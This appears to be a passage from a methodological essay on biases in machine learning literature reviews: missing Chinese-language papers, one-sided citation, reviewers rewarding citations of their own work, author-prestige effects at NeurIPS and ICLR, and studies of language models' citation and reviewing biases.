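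Estimates of each country's share of AI papers have a similar weakness. Hung (2025) used the free index OpenAlex to calculate that the United States and the European Union together published over 57% of AI papers in 2000 and that their share has since fallen. If OpenAlex is missing many Chinese-language papers, the true US and EU share in 2000 was lower than this estimate, and the size of the fall is uncertain.

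Nobody appears to have measured whether Chinese-language machine learning papers report different results from English ones. All of the work above counts papers without comparing their findings. The medical evidence supports guesses in both directions. Chinese-language papers should report smaller gains if Chinese researchers send their strongest results to international conferences, but they could report larger gains if Chinese-language journals are less strict about weak baselines.

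Researchers could test for language bias in machine learning by copying Egger's design, which compares pairs of papers by the same first author, one in each language. They should compare the size of the gain over the baseline, because the new method probably beats the baseline in nearly every paper in both languages, so counting wins would show little.

### Deciding whether another language matters

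The German agency's results suggest searching in another language when its speakers do much of the work on the question. In machine learning, that includes Chinese text processing, models trained on Chinese hospital records, and systems for Chinese factories or courts. Searching in Chinese matters less for a general method on a standard benchmark, because Chinese teams working on those usually want an international audience. A reviewer who is unsure whether to do a full search can look up the method's name in a Chinese database and count the relevant papers, which takes a few minutes.

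Comparisons between countries need particular care. In *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones*, Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues (2026) concluded that China leads in fast-growing research areas, including within AI, but lags in work that opens unexpected directions. They may be right, but they excluded non-English articles from their main data, so they judged Chinese research only by the part published in English.

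Languages other than Chinese are also worth considering. In ETO's database, which covers all subjects, Japanese is the most common title language after English, at 5%, though the loss of Chinese sources probably affects that ranking.

### Searching and reading Chinese papers

Choosing "all languages" in an English-language database isn't enough, as the arthritis review with ten databases and five Chinese papers shows. CNKI is the obvious place to start, and its distributor, East View, advertises a search that works across Chinese and English. A second Chinese database is worth adding because CNKI held only 66 of the 102 Chinese-language articles in Jia's sample, while its rival Wanfang held 101. Most of the gap came from one medical association's journals, so it may be smaller in computer science.

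The search terms should come from Chinese papers rather than a dictionary. For example, "large language model" can appear as 大语言模型 or the shorter 大模型, literally "large model". Chinese papers often use the English names of methods and benchmarks, so the query should include those too. A Chinese-speaking researcher in the field can check the list in a few minutes.

Abstracts are usually enough for a first screening, and many Chinese papers come with one in English. East View's *Academic Reference*, a CNKI portal for foreign readers, has more than 17 million English abstracts. A language model can translate the others. Current systems are far better than the Google Translate of 2013, when a test cited by Cohen and colleagues found that readers using it got about a fifth of the items from Chinese papers wrong more than half the time. Someone who reads Chinese should still check a sample of the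 full papers, especially which row of a results table is the baseline and how the authors tuned it.

From 1 April 2023, foreign users could no longer download the full text of theses, conference proceedings, patents and statistics from CNKI, after China's internet regulator imposed new oversight rules, according to *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023). Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* reports that the main journals database stayed open. The California Digital Library's notice *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* reports that access began to return in mid-March 2024 and should now be complete for the University of California's suspended databases. Stanford Libraries also list conference proceedings and theses among the restored material.

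A reader with a university subscription can probably search CNKI today, even though ETO cannot get the data it needs for a large database. Subscriptions differ, so it is best to ask a librarian which parts are accessible and to record the date of the search.

### Testing whether a conclusion would survive

Reading every paper in another language is often impractical, but a short calculation shows whether the unread ones could change the answer. Suppose an English search finds 20 papers on a method, with an average gain of 1.5 points over a well-tuned baseline. The method costs more to run, so it is worth using only if the average gain is at least 1 point.

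The English papers exceed that threshold by 0.5 points each, or 10 points in total. The overall average would fall below 1 only if the missing papers fell short by more than 10 points in total. That is an average shortfall of just over 1 point each if 10 papers are missing, or just over 0.25 points each if 40 are missing.

| Missing papers | The conclusion fails if their average gain is below |
|---|---|
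| 10 | 0 points |
| 20 | 0.5 points |
| 40 | 0.75 points |
| 80 | 0.88 points |

If a Chinese search finds 10 relevant papers, the conclusion is fairly safe, because the method would have to make results worse on average in those papers to overturn it. If the search finds 40, the reader should choose ten at random and extract their results. If those ten average 0.7 points, the estimated overall average is (20 × 1.5 + 40 × 0.7) / 60, or 0.97, just below the threshold. But if individual papers vary by about 0.6 points, the average of ten has a standard error of about 0.2, which is too large to tell which side of the threshold the overall average is on. The reader should then extract the results of the other 30, or report that the conclusion depends on them.

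If the ten papers had averaged 1.4 points, the reader could reasonably have stopped there. The calculation gives every paper equal weight and assumes they measure the gain in comparable ways. It also does not correct for publication bias in either language.

The write-up should give the languages and databases searched, the number of papers excluded for their language, and the result of this test, whatever it is. Many reviews don't even state their language criteria. *The prevalence of and factors associated with inclusion of non-English language studies* cites a sample of 300 Cochrane reviews in which 35% stated none and another 27% openly excluded non-English studies. Readers learn much more from "We found 40 papers in Chinese and read ten" than from "we included papers in English". The write-up should also distinguish languages that nobody searched from papers that were found but not read.

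## Checking whether the references are one-sided

Following references is a good way to find papers, but it depends on what earlier authors chose to cite. If they mostly cited papers that support a claim, a reader will find little evidence against it, even if the tests of the claim were evenly split.

Authors can cite one-sidedly without meaning to. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski link one-sided referencing to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. In the published lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher on children's language problems describes citing three twin studies in talks for a year or two and forgetting a fourth that disagreed with them, despite having worked with its authors.

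### How selective citing can make a claim look settled

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the citations behind the claim that muscle fibres in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, contain abnormal amounts of β amyloid (a protein known from Alzheimer's disease) or its precursors. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations supporting their statements.

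Ten of the papers reported the laboratory data that mattered most. Four of them, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or refuted it. Later papers cited these ten 214 times, and 94% of those citations went to the four supporting papers, or about 50 each, compared with two for each critical paper. Three of the critical papers came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 of them. Two others came from the same laboratory as the supporting papers, so the bias seems to have been against the findings and not against the people who reported them.

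No later paper tried to refute the contrary data. Most authors may never have seen it, because they relied on reviews. Greenberg counted every chain of citations that led from one paper to another in support of the claim, and 95% of the chains ran through four reviews by the same research group. (There were 220,553 supporting chains and 28 critical ones, but chains multiply as a literature grows. The direct citations, 636 supporting and 21 critical, give a fairer picture.)

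Some authors also misreported what they cited. Three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although it had found nothing in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. A related idea, that the protein builds up early in the disease, began as a hypothesis. Later papers stated it as fact and cited the papers that had only proposed it.

Greenberg then built a simulated version of the literature in which every supporting statement also acknowledged the contrary data available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became "authorities" on the same network measure that had picked out the supporting papers. Selective citing was therefore enough to make an open question look settled. Greenberg ran no experiments on whether the claim was true, and the study covered only one claim, so it can't show how common the problem is.

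*Scientific citations favor positive results* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) pooled 52 studies of citation bias. Papers with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as other papers, and papers whose authors said they had confirmed their hypothesis received 2.7 times as many. Gøtzsche points out in *Citation bias* that the review missed his 1987 study of the subject, even though three of the included studies cited it. Most of the 52 studies were biomedical, and the evidence was weakest in the natural sciences, so these ratios are only a rough guide to machine learning.

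### Auditing the citations for one claim

A reader can do a small version of Greenberg's analysis for a narrow machine learning claim, such as "this method beats a well-tuned baseline that uses the same amount of compute". The reader first lists every paper that tested the claim, leaving out reviews and papers that only repeat it.

This list should come from a database search. In *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* (a chemical used in plastics), Urlings, Duyx and colleagues (2019) deliberately did not look for papers in reference lists. Reference lists lead to papers that somebody has already cited, so they would miss the neglected ones. This list should also include results from later papers that used the method as a baseline.

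The reader then sorts the tests into supporting and contrary ones based on the data, since the abstract can disagree with it. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, a study of research on childhood asthma, found that how often a paper was cited seemed to depend on the conclusion its authors stated, not the one that followed from its data.

Next, the reader collects the later papers that make or rely on the claim and checks which of the tests each one cites. Each pairing of a later paper with an earlier test counts as one possible citation, but some pairings are unfair to count because the test had only just appeared. Gøtzsche counted only trials published more than two years before the paper citing them, but a gap of a few months is probably enough in machine learning, where preprints circulate quickly.

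Suppose 40 later papers could each have cited six supporting tests and six contrary ones, which makes 240 possible citations to each group. If the papers made 120 citations to the supporting tests and 48 to the contrary ones, the citation rates are 50% and 20%, and their ratio is 2.5.

Published analyses often give an odds ratio instead, which looks larger. The odds of a citation are 1 to 1 for the supporting tests and 1 to 4 for the contrary ones, so the odds ratio is 4. The two measures are close only when citations are rare. In the bisphenol A study, authors made 808 of 12,432 possible citations, or 6.5%, so the odds ratio of about 1.5 in favour of positive studies is close to the ordinary ratio.

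One famous paper can produce much of the difference. If all 40 papers cited the same supporting test, the other five supporting tests received 80 of 200 possible citations, or 40%, and the ratio falls from 2.5 to 2 without the famous test. The sample is also small, because the 480 possible citations concern only 12 tests. To check whether chance could explain the ratio, the reader can split the 12 tests into two groups of six in all 924 possible ways and count how many splits give a ratio of 2.5 or more. If only a few dozen do, chance is an unlikely explanation.

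### Ruling out age, venue and quality

Authors may cite supporting tests more often for reasons unrelated to the results, such as the tests' age, which is the easiest to check. Gøtzsche describes reviews of pneumonia vaccines that cited unsupportive trials twice as often as supportive ones. All seven trials from before 1980 were supportive and six of the seven later ones were not, so the reviewers may have preferred recent trials rather than unsupportive ones.

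In machine learning the order is often the same, because a method's inventors publish before its critics do. Suppose five of the six supporting tests in the example appeared early and five of the six contrary tests appeared late.

| | Citations to supporting tests | Citations to contrary tests |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests | 115 of 200 (57.5%) | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |
| Late tests | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 25 of 200 (12.5%) |
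| All tests | 120 of 240 (50%) | 48 of 240 (20%) |

The totals are the same as before, but within each period the later papers cited supporting and contrary tests at the same rate, so age explains the whole ratio of 2.5. Age could not have explained all of it if later papers had cited supporting tests at a higher rate within each period.

Venue is harder to deal with. Gøtzsche describes an analysis of 458 medical articles by Jannot and colleagues, in which significant studies received twice as many citations as the others. The difference disappeared after adjustment for journal prestige. Jannot and colleagues warned that this adjustment may be a mistake, because a significant result may get a study into a better journal, which then brings it more citations. Adjusting for the journal would then remove part of the effect being measured. Someone asking whether authors pick references by their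 results should compare tests from similar venues. Someone asking whether the references give a fair sample of the evidence should use the unadjusted ratio, because tests are missing from the sample whatever the reason they were left out.

The best justification for an uneven count is that the more-cited tests are of higher quality, since authors ought to prefer careful tests. In machine learning, a reader can check this by giving each test one point each for several seeds, a tuned baseline, more than one dataset and released code, ideally before looking at the citation counts. Quality does not always explain an uneven count. *Don't Let the Truth Get in the Way of a Good Story* found that, in a small group of studies on job strain and heart disease, the better studies were not cited more often, but those reporting higher risks were.

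Repeating the count without self-citations is also worthwhile, because a method's inventors may write many of the later papers, and their habits can then look like those of a whole field. In the bisphenol A study, sharing an author with the citing paper multiplied a paper's odds of being cited by about five.

If the ratio is still lopsided after these checks, readers cannot rely on the later papers for a fair account of the evidence. The claim may still be true, and readers should judge it from the list of all 12 tests, which they already have.

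### Regional separation at NeurIPS

Reference lists can also be one-sided because groups of researchers do not read each other's work. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (*One Venue, Two Conferences*, 2022) looked for this in NeurIPS papers from 2012 to 2021. They labelled each paper as American, Chinese or European by its authors' institutions, dropped papers with authors from more than one region, and counted whose work each group cited.

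| Citing papers | Citations to American work | Citations to Chinese work |
|---|---|---|
| American | 41% | 9% |
| Chinese | 34% | 21% |

American papers made up 60% of the dataset and Chinese papers 34%, so Zhao and colleagues concluded that each group cites the other too little. But by the same standard, American papers also cite American work too little (41% against 60%). The dataset's shares are the wrong baseline because the cited papers include older work and work from outside NeurIPS. It is safer to compare the two rows of the table, which show that American papers cited Chinese work less than half as often as Chinese papers did.

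The table can't show whether American authors cite Chinese work too little or Chinese authors cite it too much. Studies of science as a whole support both readings. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) reports that Chinese researchers cite American work far more than the reverse, and that Americans show almost no tendency to cite Chinese work. *Paper tiger?* (2025), by Azoulay and co-authors, compares citations with what each country's size would predict and finds that China favours its own research more than any other major country does.

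Zhao and colleagues' NeurIPS figures cover only 1,792 of the 9,460 papers they began with, partly because they had no author information for 43% of the papers and partly because they removed large multinational companies. Some of the separation probably reflects different research topics. For example, tracking several people or objects through video is popular in China, while many North American researchers avoid it because of concerns about surveillance data.

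Whatever the cause, an auditor whose citation search starts only from American papers may miss Chinese tests of the same method, even when those tests are in English and at the same conference. It is best to calculate citation rates separately for each region.

### Citing the reviewers

Authors also have a reason to cite people who may review their paper, and that reason has little to do with evidence. In *Cite-seeing and Reviewing*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) tested whether citing a reviewer helps a submission at two conferences, ICML 2020 and the 2021 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation.

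They compared the scores of reviewers whose work a paper cited with those of reviewers of the same paper whose work it did not cite, so the paper's quality could not explain the difference. They also adjusted for each reviewer's expertise, seniority and interest in reviewing the paper. A reviewer can fairly mark a paper down for ignoring relevant work, so they removed the cases of this that they found. They could not remove them in the larger ICML analysis, where they estimated that the problem affected about 5% of the pairings of papers with uncited reviewers.

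Reviewers gave higher scores to papers that cited them, by 0.23 points on a five-point scale at the economics conference and 0.16 on a six-point scale at ICML. A stricter ICML comparison, which matched reviewers on all the same characteristics, found a difference of 0.42, but it covered only 60 papers and had a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.73. Stelmakh and colleagues calculated that one extra point from one reviewer raises a paper's position in the ranking by 11% on average. An extra 0.16 points would raise it by about 2%, which matters only for papers near the cut-off.

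The study was observational, so another difference between the reviewers could explain the result. For example, a reviewer whose work a paper builds on may like that kind of research. Barnett's later and larger study, *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?*, casts some doubt on the effect. It compared reviewers of the same article, using more than 37,000 reviews from four journals that publish their reviews. Reviewers cited in the first version of an article were no more likely than the others to approve it (odds ratio 0.84, interval 0.69 to 1.03).

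Barnett did find an effect in later rounds, after reviewers had made requests. In 441 cases, a reviewer whose work the article did not cite included their own papers in the first review. When the authors added a citation, 92% of these reviewers approved the next version, compared with 76% when the authors did not. Authors who ignore this request may ignore others too, so the citation may not account for the whole gap. The journals were mostly outside computer science, and reviewers may behave better when the public can read their reviews.

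Even a small or imagined reward can change what authors cite. In a survey that Stelmakh and colleagues describe, over 40% of authors said they would add unnecessary citations before submitting to a journal known for asking for them. The likely reviewers of a paper about a method include people who invented or use the method, and their published results are mostly positive. Authors who add unnecessary citations therefore probably add more that support the method than contradict it, though neither study measured this.

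### Citations written by language models

*Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) proposes that AI tools check references before publication and mark where authors should cite other work. This would correct one-sided referencing only if the models cited contrary work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, found that language models write critical citations less often than people do.

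They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and removed each of the 63,944 sentences that contained a citation, one at a time. Six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, then filled each gap. Each model received the paper's title, venue and year, the section heading, the sentences just before and after the gap, and the number of works the original sentence cited. It had to name that many real papers and write a new sentence citing them. All 1,746 papers had appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

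Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled each human and model sentence as supporting, contrasting or mentioning, without seeing the titles of the cited papers. A contrasting citation refers to a rival approach, a contradictory finding, or a baseline that the paper improves on or disagrees with. Of the citations humans wrote, 19% were contrasting, compared with 10.7% to 17.2% for the six models. Five of the six also wrote more supporting citations than humans, up to 41% compared with 21%. When the human sentence was contrasting, the models wrote a supporting one instead in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases, and the reverse happened in 3.6% to 7.6%.

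These figures depend on Gemini's labels, so three people independently labelled 90 of the human sentences. Gemini's label matched the majority's on 73% of them (kappa 0.60). The paper's limitations section says nobody checked the labels against human judgement, but its appendix describes this check. The annotators also labelled GPT-5.1's replacements, which existed for 77 of the 90 sentences. By majority vote, contrasting citations fell from 26% in the human sentences to 18% in the replacements, and supporting ones rose from 37% to 55%.

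The fall in contrasting citations is weaker evidence than it looks. It amounts to about six sentences, and a second human author filling the same gaps would probably also have written fewer, because the sample contained 30 sentences of each type and so had a much higher share of contrasting ones than the full set. This can't explain the rise in supporting citations, because those were overrepresented in the sample too. The human check therefore supports the finding that GPT-5.1 is more approving, but provides little evidence on whether it is less critical. The evidence for that comes from the full set, which Gemini labelled. When Liu and colleagues repeated the labelling with a different model, the six models' contrasting shares were even lower, at 5% to 10%.

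A fill-in task also differs from how people use these tools. An author who asks a model for a draft usually supplies notes, results and papers, then edits the output. Liu and colleagues tested part of this by giving GPT-5.1 more context. On a set of 600 gaps, its contrasting share was 10.0% with one sentence on each side, 10.4% with the full paragraph and 10.9% with the abstract as well. Live web search did not raise it either. They did not test whether asking for contrary evidence, the obvious remedy, makes a model write more critical citations. All six models are older than the leading models of late 2026.

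The study's main limitation as a test of one-sided referencing is its definition of a contrasting citation, which includes citing a baseline to report beating it. Such citations help the author's own case, so a model could write fewer of them and still report the evidence on a claim fairly. A better test would give models a claim with known tests for and against it, ask them to summarise the evidence, and apply the audit to what they cite.

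When the models did write contrasting citations, they chose work 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the work humans chose, so they may miss recent failed replications. They also preferred highly cited papers. But they cited the authors' own papers or those of direct collaborators in at most 1.6% of cases, compared with 7% to 10% for humans, so their drafts may contain less of the self-citation that can distort a count. That comparison covers only the quarter or so of citations for which the team could trace a link between the authors.

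Language models can still reduce the work of an audit by labelling whether each citation supports or disputes the earlier test. In the check by human annotators, Gemini found 80% of the contrasting sentences, but a third of the sentences it labelled contrasting were mislabelled. An auditor using a model should read every citation it labels contrasting and a random sample of the rest.

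## Allowing for author reputation in peer review

Most large machine learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but many reviewers can find out who wrote a paper, and knowing may change the score they give it. Readers who treat acceptance at a good venue as a sign of quality are therefore relying on decisions that may be biased by reputation and that also depend heavily on chance.

### How much acceptance tells a reader

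NeurIPS has twice measured how much chance affects its review decisions. In 2014 the organisers sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The committees disagreed on 25.9% of them (*The Review Lottery*, 2026). NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports disagreement on 23% of the papers and estimates that about half of the accepted list would change if the process ran again.

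Suppose two committees each accept one paper in four, as NeurIPS did in 2025, and disagree on 23% of papers. Both then accept the same 13.5% of papers, and each accepts another 11.5% that the other rejects. A paper that the first committee accepted has a 54% chance of being accepted by the second (13.5 / 25), and a paper that it rejected has a 15% chance (11.5 / 75). If both committees chose at random, either paper would have a 25% chance. Acceptance therefore carries some information but is far from a reliable test.

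Agreement between committees also does not necessarily reflect good judgement, because two committees that both favour famous authors will agree more often. Reviewers' scores are poor predictors of later influence. In *An Open Review of OpenReview*, Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) studied the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Among ordinary accepted papers, the rank correlation between reviewers' scores and citation rate was only 0.17.

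### Showing reviewers the names at random

Papers by well-known authors tend to score higher. This may be a halo effect, or well-known authors may write better papers, or both. The cleanest way to separate the two explanations is to vary what reviewers know about the authors while keeping the paper the same.

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) tested how authors' names and affiliations affect reviews at a conference on web search and data mining. They split the reviewers into two groups at random and showed only one group the names and affiliations. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, though 47 papers received only three reviews. Seeing the names and affiliations multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for famous authors, 1.58 for authors at top universities and 2.10 for authors at four large technology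 companies. For a paper with a 25% chance of a positive review, those effects would raise the chance to about 35%, 35% and 41%. The average score was about the same in both groups, so the names and affiliations seem to have helped some papers at the expense of others.

*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) identified a weakness in the experiment. To control for quality, Tomkins and colleagues used the average score from the two reviewers who had not seen the names. Those scores were noisy, with a correlation of only 0.38 between reviewers of the same paper. If papers from top companies really are better, a noisy score captures only part of the difference. Among papers with equal blinded scores, the company papers would still be better on average, and unbiased reviewers would prefer them. In simulations with no bias, the test could falsely detect bias half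 the time or more, instead of the intended 5%.

By a rough calculation, the average of two scores that correlate at 0.38 has a reliability of about 0.55, so it misses about 45% of any real gap. To produce the company effect without bias, company papers would have to be better than the rest by about 1.1 standard deviations of the blinded score. The university and fame effects would need gaps of about 0.7 standard deviations. These gaps are large, so noise probably explains only part of the effects.

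Reviewers who saw the names also bid for fewer papers, about 20 each against 25, and their bids favoured top institutions, so papers may have been matched to reviewers differently in the two groups. *Pandora's Box* describes an experiment that avoids both problems by using a single paper, written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known former student of his. Of the researchers invited to review it, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named only Smith, 28.5% when it named only Inoua, and 30.7% when it named nobody. The organisers then randomly assigned reviewers who had agreed without seeing a name to a version of the paper naming Smith, Inoua or nobody. The version naming Smith got the highest marks.

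### Papers with a rejection on their record

The best evidence for a horn effect in machine learning comes from Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Prior and Prejudice*. They recruited 133 novice reviewers, mostly master's students, PhD students and recent graduates of leading American universities, and gave each of them one of 19 papers. The first page had a short checklist, which for a random half of the reviewers included an extra line stating that NeurIPS 2019 had rejected the paper.

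Reviewers who saw that line gave scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% interval 0.24 to 1.30). They rated the paper's quality 0.46 points lower on a five-point scale, the largest difference among the specific criteria. They rated originality 0.21 points lower, which chance could explain.

The participants were competing for places as reviewers at the 2020 ICML conference, and some may have used the rejection as an opportunity to look rigorous. Experienced reviewers might react less, but about 35% of that conference's reviewers were similarly junior, and every submission had at least one. If one of a paper's four reviewers scores it 0.78 points lower, its average falls by about 0.2.

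Reviewers can sometimes find out that a paper was rejected before. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to declare earlier rejections, and ICLR keeps rejected papers online with their reviews. Reviewers have some reason to be suspicious of these papers, since rejected papers are weaker on average. But a second rejection may be partly due to the first, so two rejections are weaker evidence of a poor paper than they appear.

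Revision may also offset the handicap. In each of the four years that Tran and colleagues studied, papers that had been online for more than three months before ICLR's deadline had higher acceptance rates than newer ones. They think the older papers are mostly resubmissions, but some may come from well-organised teams that finish early.

Clumsy English can have a similar effect. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) cites Lepp and Smith, who found that ICLR reviewers were especially critical of writing by authors in countries where English is less widely spoken. Some of that criticism may be fair, but prose quality reveals little about whether the authors tuned their baselines.

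### When ICLR hid the names

ICLR showed reviewers the authors' names until 2017 and hid them from 2018. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, examined 5,027 submissions from the years around the change. They first found no sign that the straight-line relationship between authors' prestige and scores had weakened (p = 0.68). When they then divided each year's papers into thirds by prestige, the top third scored lower in 2018 than in 2017 (p = 0.0035), and the scores of the other two thirds did not change significantly.

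This result holds up fairly well, although it deserves suspicion because it appeared only after the first test failed. It survives a correction for three comparisons (3 × 0.0035 is about 0.01), and the same comparison between 2018 and 2019, when both years were double-blind, found nothing. Still, the papers and reviewers also changed between 2017 and 2018, so blinding may not be the only cause.

Acceptance rates did not change significantly for any group. At the time, ICLR accepted about half of its papers, and many papers by prestigious authors were good enough to get in without a bonus. The same bonus could change more decisions at a conference that accepts a quarter of its papers.

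*Uncovering Latent Biases in Text* (2020) points out that blinding was also incomplete, because ICLR allowed preprints. But the share of papers that first appeared online after the decisions rose from 12% in 2017 to 55% in 2018.

Sun and colleagues found a clearer change in 2020, when ICLR replaced its ten-point scale with four possible scores. The link between prestige and acceptance weakened that year (p = 0.029). Sun and colleagues suggest that a coarser scale gives reviewers less room to express a slight preference for famous authors. But a noisier review process would also weaken the link, and Tran and colleagues estimate that ICLR's decisions became less repeatable in 2020.

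### Decisions on papers with equal scores

Another approach is to compare papers that reviewers scored equally to see which ones area chairs accepted. Tran and colleagues used ICLR's 2020 submissions to predict acceptance from the average score, whether an author came from a top-ten university, and the citations per paper of the last author, who is usually the senior researcher.

Compared with an author with no citations, an average last author gained the equivalent of 0.16 points of reviewer score, and a last author two standard deviations above average gained 0.29. The difference between the two was therefore only about 0.13 points.

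Papers from top-ten universities gained 0.15 points. When Tran and colleagues allowed for the last author's reputation, the university effect had a p-value of 0.072, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05, although they describe it as significant. Most of the effect came from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell, whose papers gained 0.67 points if a preprint was online during review. That figure is probably too high, because Tran and colleagues singled out these three universities for doing unusually well in the same data.

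Papers with equal scores can also differ in quality. An area chair who reads the reviews may notice strengths that the average score hides. This is the same problem of noisy measurement as in the experiment by Tomkins and colleagues. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) partly avoids it by splitting ICLR papers according to whether a preprint had made the authors identifiable. Among papers with equal scores, less prestigious authors had a disadvantage of 3.4 percentage points where a preprint existed and 0.2 where it did not. A hidden difference in quality should appear in both groups, unless it results from authors' choices about posting preprints.

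### The ICLR 2026 study

In November 2025, a bug in OpenReview, the website where ICLR and many other conferences run peer review, exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it about an hour after ICLR learned of it, but someone had already copied the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers. Reviewers then faced harassment and offers of bribes. ICLR froze the discussions, gave every paper a new area chair and restored the original reviews. ACL, the main association for research on language processing, threatened to ban anyone who misused the leaked information.

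The leak led some researchers to call for fully open review. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how that would affect authors, using more than 18,000 reviewed submissions to ICLR 2026. (They are a different team from the one that studied citations at NeurIPS.) They counted a paper as open if a preprint was on arXiv before review began, and as blind if none appeared until after the decisions. They excluded papers whose preprints appeared in between.

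They sorted institutions into ten tiers of prestige and measured how much the average score, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose per tier. For blind papers, this slope should reflect quality alone, because the reviewers cannot see who wrote them. For open papers, it should also include any halo effect, so the difference between the slopes estimates that effect.

| Whose institution counts | Blind slope | Open slope | Gap over nine tiers (points) | p-value |
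|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.06 | 0.306 |
| Most prestigious author | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.14 | 0.041 |
| Average of all authors | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.19 | 0.008 |

Chance could easily explain the smallest estimate. The largest is probably somewhat too high because it is the best of three. In every row, most of the relationship between prestige and score also appears in blind papers. When prestige is averaged over all authors, blind papers from the top tier score about 0.45 points higher than those from the bottom tier, which suggests either that the papers differ in quality or that reviewers guessed the authors.

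A gap of 0.19 points is small, since a paper's average rises by 0.5 if one of four reviewers moves up a single step on ICLR's scale. But it can still matter near the cut-off. Zhao and colleagues estimated how much one tier of prestige raises a paper's chance of reaching each possible score. For open papers, with prestige measured by the most prestigious author, one tier raised the chance of averaging at least 2 by 0.2 percentage points, at least 4.5 by 2.5 percentage points, and at least 7 by 0.3 percentage points.

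Any small shift in scores would produce this pattern, because most papers score in the middle of the scale, and blind papers show a similar peak at about 3.5. The pattern is therefore weak evidence of a halo effect, but it shows where such an effect would change decisions. At the rate implied by these figures, a gap of 0.14 points changes the chance of averaging at least 4.5 by about 5 percentage points.

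### Authors choose whether to post

The weak point of the ICLR 2026 study is that authors decide whether to post a preprint. Suppose no reviewer looks at preprints. If famous laboratories post only their best papers early while other groups post papers regardless of quality, the famous laboratories' open papers will score higher on average than their blind ones, and the other groups' open and blind papers will score about the same. Scores will then rise more steeply with reputation among open papers than among blind ones, even without a halo effect.

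Zhao and colleagues found that open papers came from more prestigious institutions, and they call their estimate an upper bound. The true effect could still be larger, because if lesser-known groups post only their best work and better-known groups don't, that selection would hide part of the halo effect.

Reviewers of an "open" paper may also not know who wrote it. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers at the 2021 ICML conference, and more than a third admitted searching online for a paper they were reviewing. Without searching, about 11% had seen preprints from the top ten institutions and 7% had seen those from other institutions. If 40% of an open paper's reviewers know who wrote it, an overall gap of 0.19 points implies a gap of almost 0.5 among them.

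The leak probably did not distort the scores much. The bug dates from the start of the period when authors replied to reviews, and ICLR reset all scores to what they were before those replies, although Zhao and colleagues describe their ratings as final ones given after discussion.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached a more reassuring conclusion about preprints. They matched 1,486 ICLR papers from 2018 to 2022 that had been posted early with similar papers that had not. The early papers were about 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted. They also received about twice as many citations over three years, which suggests they were better.

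Elazar and colleagues used citations as a negative control to remove this difference in quality. Citations depend on quality but, they assume, not on early posting. For example, if early papers were 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted and 8 points more likely to become highly cited, they would attribute only the remaining 2 points to early posting. The remaining effect was under 4 points in seven of their nine versions of the analysis and statistically insignificant in four.

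This method may subtract too much. Acceptance at ICLR increases a paper's citations, so if a visible name helps a paper get accepted, it also raises the paper's citations. The correction then removes part of the effect that Elazar and colleagues want to measure.

The two studies also measure different things. In the model that Zhao and colleagues use, a halo effect raises famous authors' scores and lowers unknown authors' scores, so early posting could have no effect on average even with a strong halo. More relevantly, Elazar and colleagues found no significant difference between groups of authors in the effect of early posting. Before the citation correction, one version of their analysis estimated the gain from posting at about 2 percentage points for top-ten institutions and 12 for the others, the opposite of what a halo effect predicts. But even with 500 matched pairs in each group, each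 estimate would have a standard error of about 3 points, so the study could easily miss a difference of 5 points.

Together, the studies suggest that knowing the authors' identities changes scores, probably by at most a few tenths of a point on ICLR's scale.

### Language models as reviewers

Many reviewers now use language models, and readers use them to judge papers too. These models also respond to author prestige, and the evidence is cleaner than it is for people because researchers can give a model the same paper many times with different author names.

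In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to rate 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, changing only the author details. When GPT-4o Mini rated papers that ICLR had accepted, it scored the version attributed to a stronger university higher in 15% of comparisons and the version attributed to a weaker university higher in 6%, with ties in the other 79%. All nine models tended to favour stronger universities, and they also favoured authors with a hundred top publications over authors with none.

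Macharla Vasu and colleagues argue that models are more biased than their ratings show. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, instead of using the single rating it gave. For one small model, Ministral 8B, the stronger university then won 69% of comparisons instead of 4%. This measure breaks ties on differences as small as 0.01 points, so the result shows a consistent bias but not necessarily a large one.

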